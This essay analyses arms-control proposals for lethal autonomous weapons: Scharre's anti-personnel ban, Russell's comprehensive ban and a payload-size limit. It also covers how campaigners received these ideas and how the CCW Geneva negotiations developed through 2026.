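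Scharre and Russell disagree mainly about whether terrorists could get tens of thousands of these drones. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps a billion dollars and still failed badly at making biological weapons. Russell replied that no companies were manufacturing and selling biological weapons, but that some already sold autonomous weapons. He argued that without a ban they would make far more, and the drones would spread as Kalashnikovs have, of which some 75 million are in private hands.

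This is a good answer to Kallenborn, but Russell's main example is weaker. He says the Kargu drones in Libya went to non-state actors despite an arms embargo. But those forces were allied to a government, so the case is better evidence that weapons get past embargoes than that terrorists can buy swarms.

Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better than his doubts about mass production. Production has since moved in the direction Russell expected. Bateman and Feldstein (2026) described states and non-state groups racing to mass-produce drones, though they also asked why full autonomy had not yet appeared. Tsybenko put the cost of his academy's drone at up to $400, so a million would cost up to $400 million, which many governments but very few terrorist groups could afford. Governments are building these drones to fight other armies, and their production is not evidence that a terrorist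 group could assemble tens of thousands and launch them together.

A government could also turn such weapons on its own people, a danger Scharre raised in his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Soldiers sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on their fellow citizens, he said, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. This concern is closer to Russell's fear of selective killing than anything in Scharre's critique of the film.

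When Scharre talks about swarms, however, he is usually thinking of battles between armies. He told 80,000 Hours that thousands of drones could coordinate their attacks faster than any human commander could, and that over several decades war might reach what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", when it moves too fast for humans to control. Drones at sea and under water would also take part, so a ban on small anti-personnel weapons would do little to prevent such a singularity.

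### Would inspections help?

Russell models his proposal on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons, but that the treaty has stopped mass production, partly because chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. He wants drone manufacturers to do the same, and to build in kill switches and software that keeps a drone within a permitted area. He thinks trying to contain the software for autonomous weapons is futile, so his proposed ban would apply to the physical weapons.

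The chair of the Lords committee asked how inspectors could tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one when the difference might be only lines of code. Russell admitted it would be very hard to stop an army from reprogramming its drones after the inspectors left. He proposed two rules for piloted weapons instead. Manufacturers would have to keep the onboard computer physically separate from the firing circuits, and the number of weapons would have to bear some relation to the number of piloting stations.

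These rules address the secret software patch that worries Scharre, but they don't suit the small drones in Ukraine very well. Many of those drones are expendable, so an army that obeyed the treaty would still need far more drones than piloting stations. Separating the circuits makes sense for a drone that drops a grenade, but if a drone explodes on impact, its computer only has to steer it into somebody, and may never need to use the firing circuit once a soldier has armed the warhead.

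In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to Russell's essay, Trager suggested giving up on a ban and trying instead to stop the most effective weapons from spreading. The major powers would keep theirs and offer security guarantees to countries that went without. Like Scharre, Trager thinks major powers will not renounce important weapons they have no substitute for. Russell also wants controls on proliferation, but he thinks they are pointless if a terrorist group can buy the weapons from a manufacturer.

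### A limit on size

In late 2019 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, invited a small group of advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. Russell writes that the discussion seemed to be making no progress until the group began to consider compromises. One was to set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would rule out small anti-personnel ones.

*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), a policy roadmap by experts who disagreed about autonomous weapons, acknowledged both the weapons' dangers and the possibility that AI could reduce harm to civilians. It noted that proposals ranged from a pre-emptive treaty to better compliance with existing law, and that states had not reached a consensus.

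The precedent for a size limit is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ordnance below 400 grams, so armies could keep artillery shells but not explosive bullets. Russia called the meeting because one of its engineers had designed a bullet that burst inside the victim, and its diplomats feared an arms race. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately. It was partly meant to spare soldiers needless injury, whereas a size limit on drones would aim to prevent swarms. In the 2021 podcast, he suggested that the threshold for drones might be a payload of five or twenty kilograms.

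Russell thinks a narrow ban would be better than nothing, because it could prevent swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction while the major powers kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. But he calls it far from ideal, because states would in practice be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, which would weaken the stigma that a total ban would maintain. He also expects that manufacturers would keep pressing for cheaper and more agile weapons, and that a black market would probably emerge. He attributes the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to their moral simplicity.

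Scharre draws much the same lesson from the history of gas. But he thinks a simple rule is of little use if the major powers reject it, so he looks for the simplest one they might accept.

Russell has also considered a narrow ban like Scharre's. In December 2017, before *Army of None* appeared, he told Crowder that a treaty might be only a partial ban, for example on anti-personnel weapons, and might allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. In 2023 he told the Lords that there was "no good case" for lethal anti-personnel weapons and that larger weapons raised different arguments. Even his total ban leaves out missile defences, which he considers autonomous but not lethal because they target missiles rather than people. The Harpy targets radars, so it would be exempt by the same test, but he has used it as an example of the autonomous weapons already on sale.

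### Four weapons under three rules

The table compares the three rules, assuming that each weapon chooses its own targets and that no human can intervene in time. The size limit applies to the weight of explosive.

| Weapon | Comprehensive ban | Scharre's target-based line | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm-sized drone that hunts people (3 g) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Kargu-2 (about 1.4 kg) | Prohibited | Prohibited if programmed to attack people | Allowed at 400 g, prohibited at 5 or 20 kg |
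| Autonomous sentry gun | Prohibited | Prohibited | Probably allowed |
| Harpy (about 23 kg) | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |

The Kargu-2 belongs in the table only if it has an autonomous mode. Turkey's ambassador told the CCW in May 2023 that nobody had ever claimed it did. Russell told the Lords that he had kept a copy of the original advertisements, which described the drone hitting human targets autonomously.

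The sentry gun is also partly hypothetical. South Korea's SGR-A1 can fire without human input but reportedly needs a person's authorisation as currently deployed, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*. Goose, in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the Campaign was not trying to ban such precursors while they kept a degree of human control. If South Korea stopped requiring authorisation, a comprehensive ban would apply. The usual exemption for defensive systems would not cover the gun, since the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* describes it as covering systems that exclusively target incoming munitions. A size limit is harder to apply, because a gun may be heavy but fire bullets with no explosive in them. Diplomats who wanted only to prevent swarms would presumably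 allow the gun.

The effect of a size limit depends heavily on where it is set. A ban on autonomous weapons under five kilograms would cover autonomous versions of the small attack drones used in Ukraine, including those that attack only vehicles, so it would restrict the armies there more than Scharre's proposed ban would. If the threshold were 400 grams, most of these drones would be legal, even ones that hunt individual soldiers. Inspectors can measure a drone's size more easily than they can check its list of targets, but they would still have to find out whether a small drone was autonomous, since piloted ones would remain legal.

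Scharre's ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the comprehensive ban Russell prefers and the size limit he might settle for would all prohibit the palm-sized drone. Scharre could support banning it without accepting Russell's prediction of massacres. A comprehensive ban would also prohibit the Harpy, an anti-radar weapon that Scharre's ban would allow. A size limit would still let an army use a sentry gun that chooses which people to shoot, which Scharre's ban would forbid.

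## How did campaigners receive the narrow ban, and what have states done with it?

Peter Burt mentioned Scharre's narrow ban briefly and fairly favorably in *Book review* (2018), which he wrote for Drone Wars UK, a British group that monitors military drones. He listed it among several "realistic alternatives to a ban treaty" and repeated Scharre's reasons for it without adding any of his own. His main criticism of the book concerned Scharre's suggestion that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, as precision weapons have. Burt objected that governments expecting fewer casualties may become more willing to go to war.

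Michael Klare praised Scharre's book in *Arms Control Today* that November and wrote at length about escalation, but did not mention the narrow ban. Sean Welsh, whose research on earlier weapons bans Scharre had used, questioned Scharre's account of the politics in a review for defense.info. Welsh suggested that non-governmental organisations had led the effort to ban land mines by appealing directly to the public. He also noted that China had backed some kind of ban on 13 April 2018, after the book went to print.

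Four leading campaigners appeared with Scharre on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* in July 2018. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Bonnie Docherty did most of Human Rights Watch's legal research on the subject. Richard Moyes ran Article 36, a non-governmental organisation working on weapons law, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher, had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The host did not ask them about a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons, and none of them brought it up. She did ask Docherty and Wareham about Scharre's point that great powers have driven many weapons treaties because they feared the weapons. Docherty replied that a treaty can have both security and humanitarian motives, and that both applied here.

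It is unclear whether these four, or Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against land mines, responded to the proposal anywhere else. The podcast therefore does not show whether the campaign welcomed or rejected the narrow ban.

### The case for going further

The campaigners explained why they wanted a broad prohibition, and several of their reasons apply to the narrow ban. Docherty argued on practical grounds that once countries have a weapon in their arsenals, nobody can confine it to certain circumstances, because dictators and other rogue actors will get hold of it and ignore the rules. She said people who favour regulation "assume the user will follow all the rules". She wanted to stop the weapons from ever existing, and like Goose she thought a ban would create a stigma that affects even countries outside the treaty.

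Scharre shares her doubts about rules on where an army may use a weapon, and the narrow ban needs no such rules because it prohibits a type of weapon everywhere. But an army could still use a legal anti-vehicle drone against soldiers by changing its list of targets.

Wareham was wary of a different partial measure. China had said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. She called this "a partial ban" and put an asterisk next to China on the Campaign's list of supporters. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist on the same podcast, explained the worry that if the weapons exist, someone may use them, by accident or otherwise. Wareham was objecting to a ban that left out certain activities, so we can't tell from her remark what she would have thought of one that left out certain targets.

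Asaro's objection is moral. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, he argues that killing is wrong unless the killer has reasons that justify it, such as self-defence. A computer applies a rule when certain conditions are met, but it doesn't understand why those conditions might justify taking a life. On this view, every killing by an autonomous weapon is arbitrary, even if the victim is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot. Asaro thinks such killings also harm everyone else, and compares them with slavery and torture, which injure their victims and lower the value of human life in any society that accepts them.

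One could reply that the commander who launches the weapon has reasons, just as a gunner does when shelling soldiers who are out of sight. Asaro answers that programming a machine in advance is not the same as making the decision to kill. His answer is convincing for a drone that roams a city for hours, but less so for one that searches a trench its operator has just looked at.

Asaro's argument supports a ban on targeting people more strongly than it supports a ban on the Harpy, which may destroy a radar with nobody near it. But the argument also applies to soldiers in a lorry, whom the narrow ban would not protect.

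Scharre himself gave two examples on the podcast of how little the distinction between people and objects may matter to the people killed. He said the Harpy looks for radars but will probably kill anyone standing next to one. He also described an attack in Nagorno-Karabakh in which a Harop, a later version of the Harpy, seems to have hit a bus full of fighters, though he thought a human had probably directed it. The narrow ban would presumably have allowed the attack even if the drone had found the bus by itself, as long as its software was looking for buses. The campaigners on the podcast did not use this argument, although it is one of the best they had.

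Moyes gave a legal reason to worry about weapons that target objects. Armies already have weapons that search a small area for the heat shape of an armoured vehicle and strike it. He regarded these as relatively accepted, because the area is limited and the strike comes soon after a commander's decision. But international humanitarian law gives commanders duties for each attack. If one weapon can search a large area for hours and strike repeatedly, the commander cannot make an informed judgement about what it will hit, and those duties lose their meaning. The problem is the same whether the weapon is searching for lorries or soldiers. The narrow ban would not address it, but the general principle of human judgement that Scharre offers as his fourth option would.

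### One ban among several

Within a few years, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people had become a standard humanitarian demand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law, called for such a ban on 12 May 2021, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). The ICRC also recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

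Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a similar treaty that December. It would cover all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data. States would prohibit those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and, separately, those that target people. They would also have to ensure that all other autonomous weapons are used only with meaningful human control.

This was a change from 2018, when Docherty had argued against relying on regulation. It also made definitions easier, because Human Rights Watch no longer had to show that Aegis fell outside the treaty. The treaty could cover Aegis and still allow it under human control. But the organisation still disagreed with Scharre, since it kept its original demand for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control and added the ban on targeting people.

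Moyes's organisation, Article 36, wants the same addition. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, its response to a joint statement of September 2025, it called a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons critical for protecting civilians, but did not expect states to agree to one soon. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says these weapons "must be prohibited", within a treaty that would also require meaningful human control over the use of force.

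The campaigners' reasons overlap only partly with Scharre's. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that developers can reduce bias in software but not eliminate it, so automated killing would fall hardest on groups that already face discrimination. It gave this as a key reason for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. Scharre also doubts that software can judge people well, but the main attraction of his proposal was that armies would give up little by accepting it.

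The ICRC's current proposal addresses a weakness in Scharre's narrow ban. In a working paper for the August 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The word "directly" suggests that a crewed tank could still be a target. But the ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning inherently military things such as tanks and radars, and Scharre's ban has no equivalent rule. Under that rule, an autonomous weapon could not lawfully target a civilian pickup truck that fighters have borrowed, since the truck is a military objective only because of how they are using it.

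In 2018 Scharre suggested that states might accept an anti-personnel ban in place of a comprehensive one. The ICRC and the campaigners want it as one part of a treaty that would also restrict weapons aimed at objects. The difference narrowed in 2024, when Scharre recommended the ban alongside a principle of human involvement and several other measures, but he still did not propose to prohibit anti-matériel autonomous weapons. The organisations do not credit him with the idea in their statements. They could easily have reached it without him, since Asaro's objection to letting machines decide to kill leads almost directly to it.

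Pursuing a narrow ban carries a tactical risk, whether it stands alone or is part of a larger package. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that policymakers disagree about whether to proceed in small steps. Some fear that a modest agreement would use up the chance of a meaningful one, while others think that even a non-binding declaration can help bring about later law. A narrow ban on its own could be the modest agreement that the first group fears. If the ban is part of a larger package, governments can negotiate the rest and leave it out, as they have done so far.

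### The Geneva drafts

By 2024 many governments wanted new rules on autonomous weapons, but far fewer called for a ban on systems that target people. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) examined 58 submissions to the UN Secretary-General from states, groups of states and international organisations. Of these, 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation and 36 supported a standard of human control. Only 12 referred to the need for a prohibition on systems designed or used to target people.

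Austria asked for such a ban on systems that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". A government that agreed with Asaro would take this to mean every system that targets people, but another might claim that its own weapons respected human dignity. China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and prohibiting the unacceptable ones, on the model of the protocol on blinding lasers. A ban on targeting people would fit into that scheme, but Automated Decision Research does not report that China suggested one.

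Meanwhile, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had begun drafting elements of a possible instrument. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no ban on targeting people. It prohibits attacks on civilians, which existing law already forbids, and autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A weapon that targeted soldiers would be legal if it met these conditions.

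One line in the draft comes closer to Scharre's proposal. It lists restricting the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects" among the measures states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Taken literally, that would rule out targeting people, as would Canning's slogan about machines targeting machines. But the measure is probably not meant as a ban on targeting people, because "should" is weaker than the language of the draft's prohibitions, and the measure's stated purpose is to protect civilians and their property, with no mention of soldiers.

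The draft has much more in common with Scharre's principle of human judgement. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. Scharre had suggested limits on time, space, targets and means of attack. The draft would probably also cover a case he left open, a drone that searches a whole town for one face, because a weapon can count as autonomous even when a human has set the parameters of the target.

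Some participants at a consultation in January 2026 asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that target people, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. At the formal session in March, delegates were still arguing about human control. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. In August the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both pressed for a ban on targeting people, but both considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations even without one.

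The group's chair later told diplomats that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. The report still affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But the final text dropped references to design, development and ethical considerations, and it covered only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch did not list a ban on targeting people among the report's good points. Since it described the late changes as weakening the text, states are very unlikely to have added one.

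The loss of ethical considerations particularly weakens the case for a ban on targeting people. International humanitarian law lets soldiers kill enemy combatants, so a text that covers only legal compliance gives states little reason to forbid machines from doing the same. In Scharre's story of the girl with the goats, the law would have permitted killing the girl. Campaigners can still argue that software will mistake civilians for combatants, but a government confident enough in its software could dismiss that argument.

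None of these accounts names a government that spoke specifically against a ban on targeting people. Russia and the United States would probably resist one, since they objected to much milder provisions, but their reported objections were to other parts of the text.

Support for negotiations still grew quickly. Article 36 had counted 42 states behind the joint statement of September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots had pointed out that a majority of the parties can agree to convene a negotiating conference, which would get around the convention's consensus rule. Supporters seemed to have enough states to do this, although states that favour negotiations in principle may not want to start them over the objections of the United States and Russia.

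In November 2026, the Review Conference gave states two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots had asked for one year of negotiations on a legal instrument, and the ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Article 36 had warned in 2025 that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

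Supporters of a ban on targeting people can still press for it while states draft the text, but under the consensus rule any party can block it. States have not decided whether the text will be legally binding, which should worry these supporters more than it would worry Scharre, who gives legal form little weight. By his reasoning, a non-binding declaration that machines must not select people as targets could be worth more than a binding treaty that required only appropriate human judgement.
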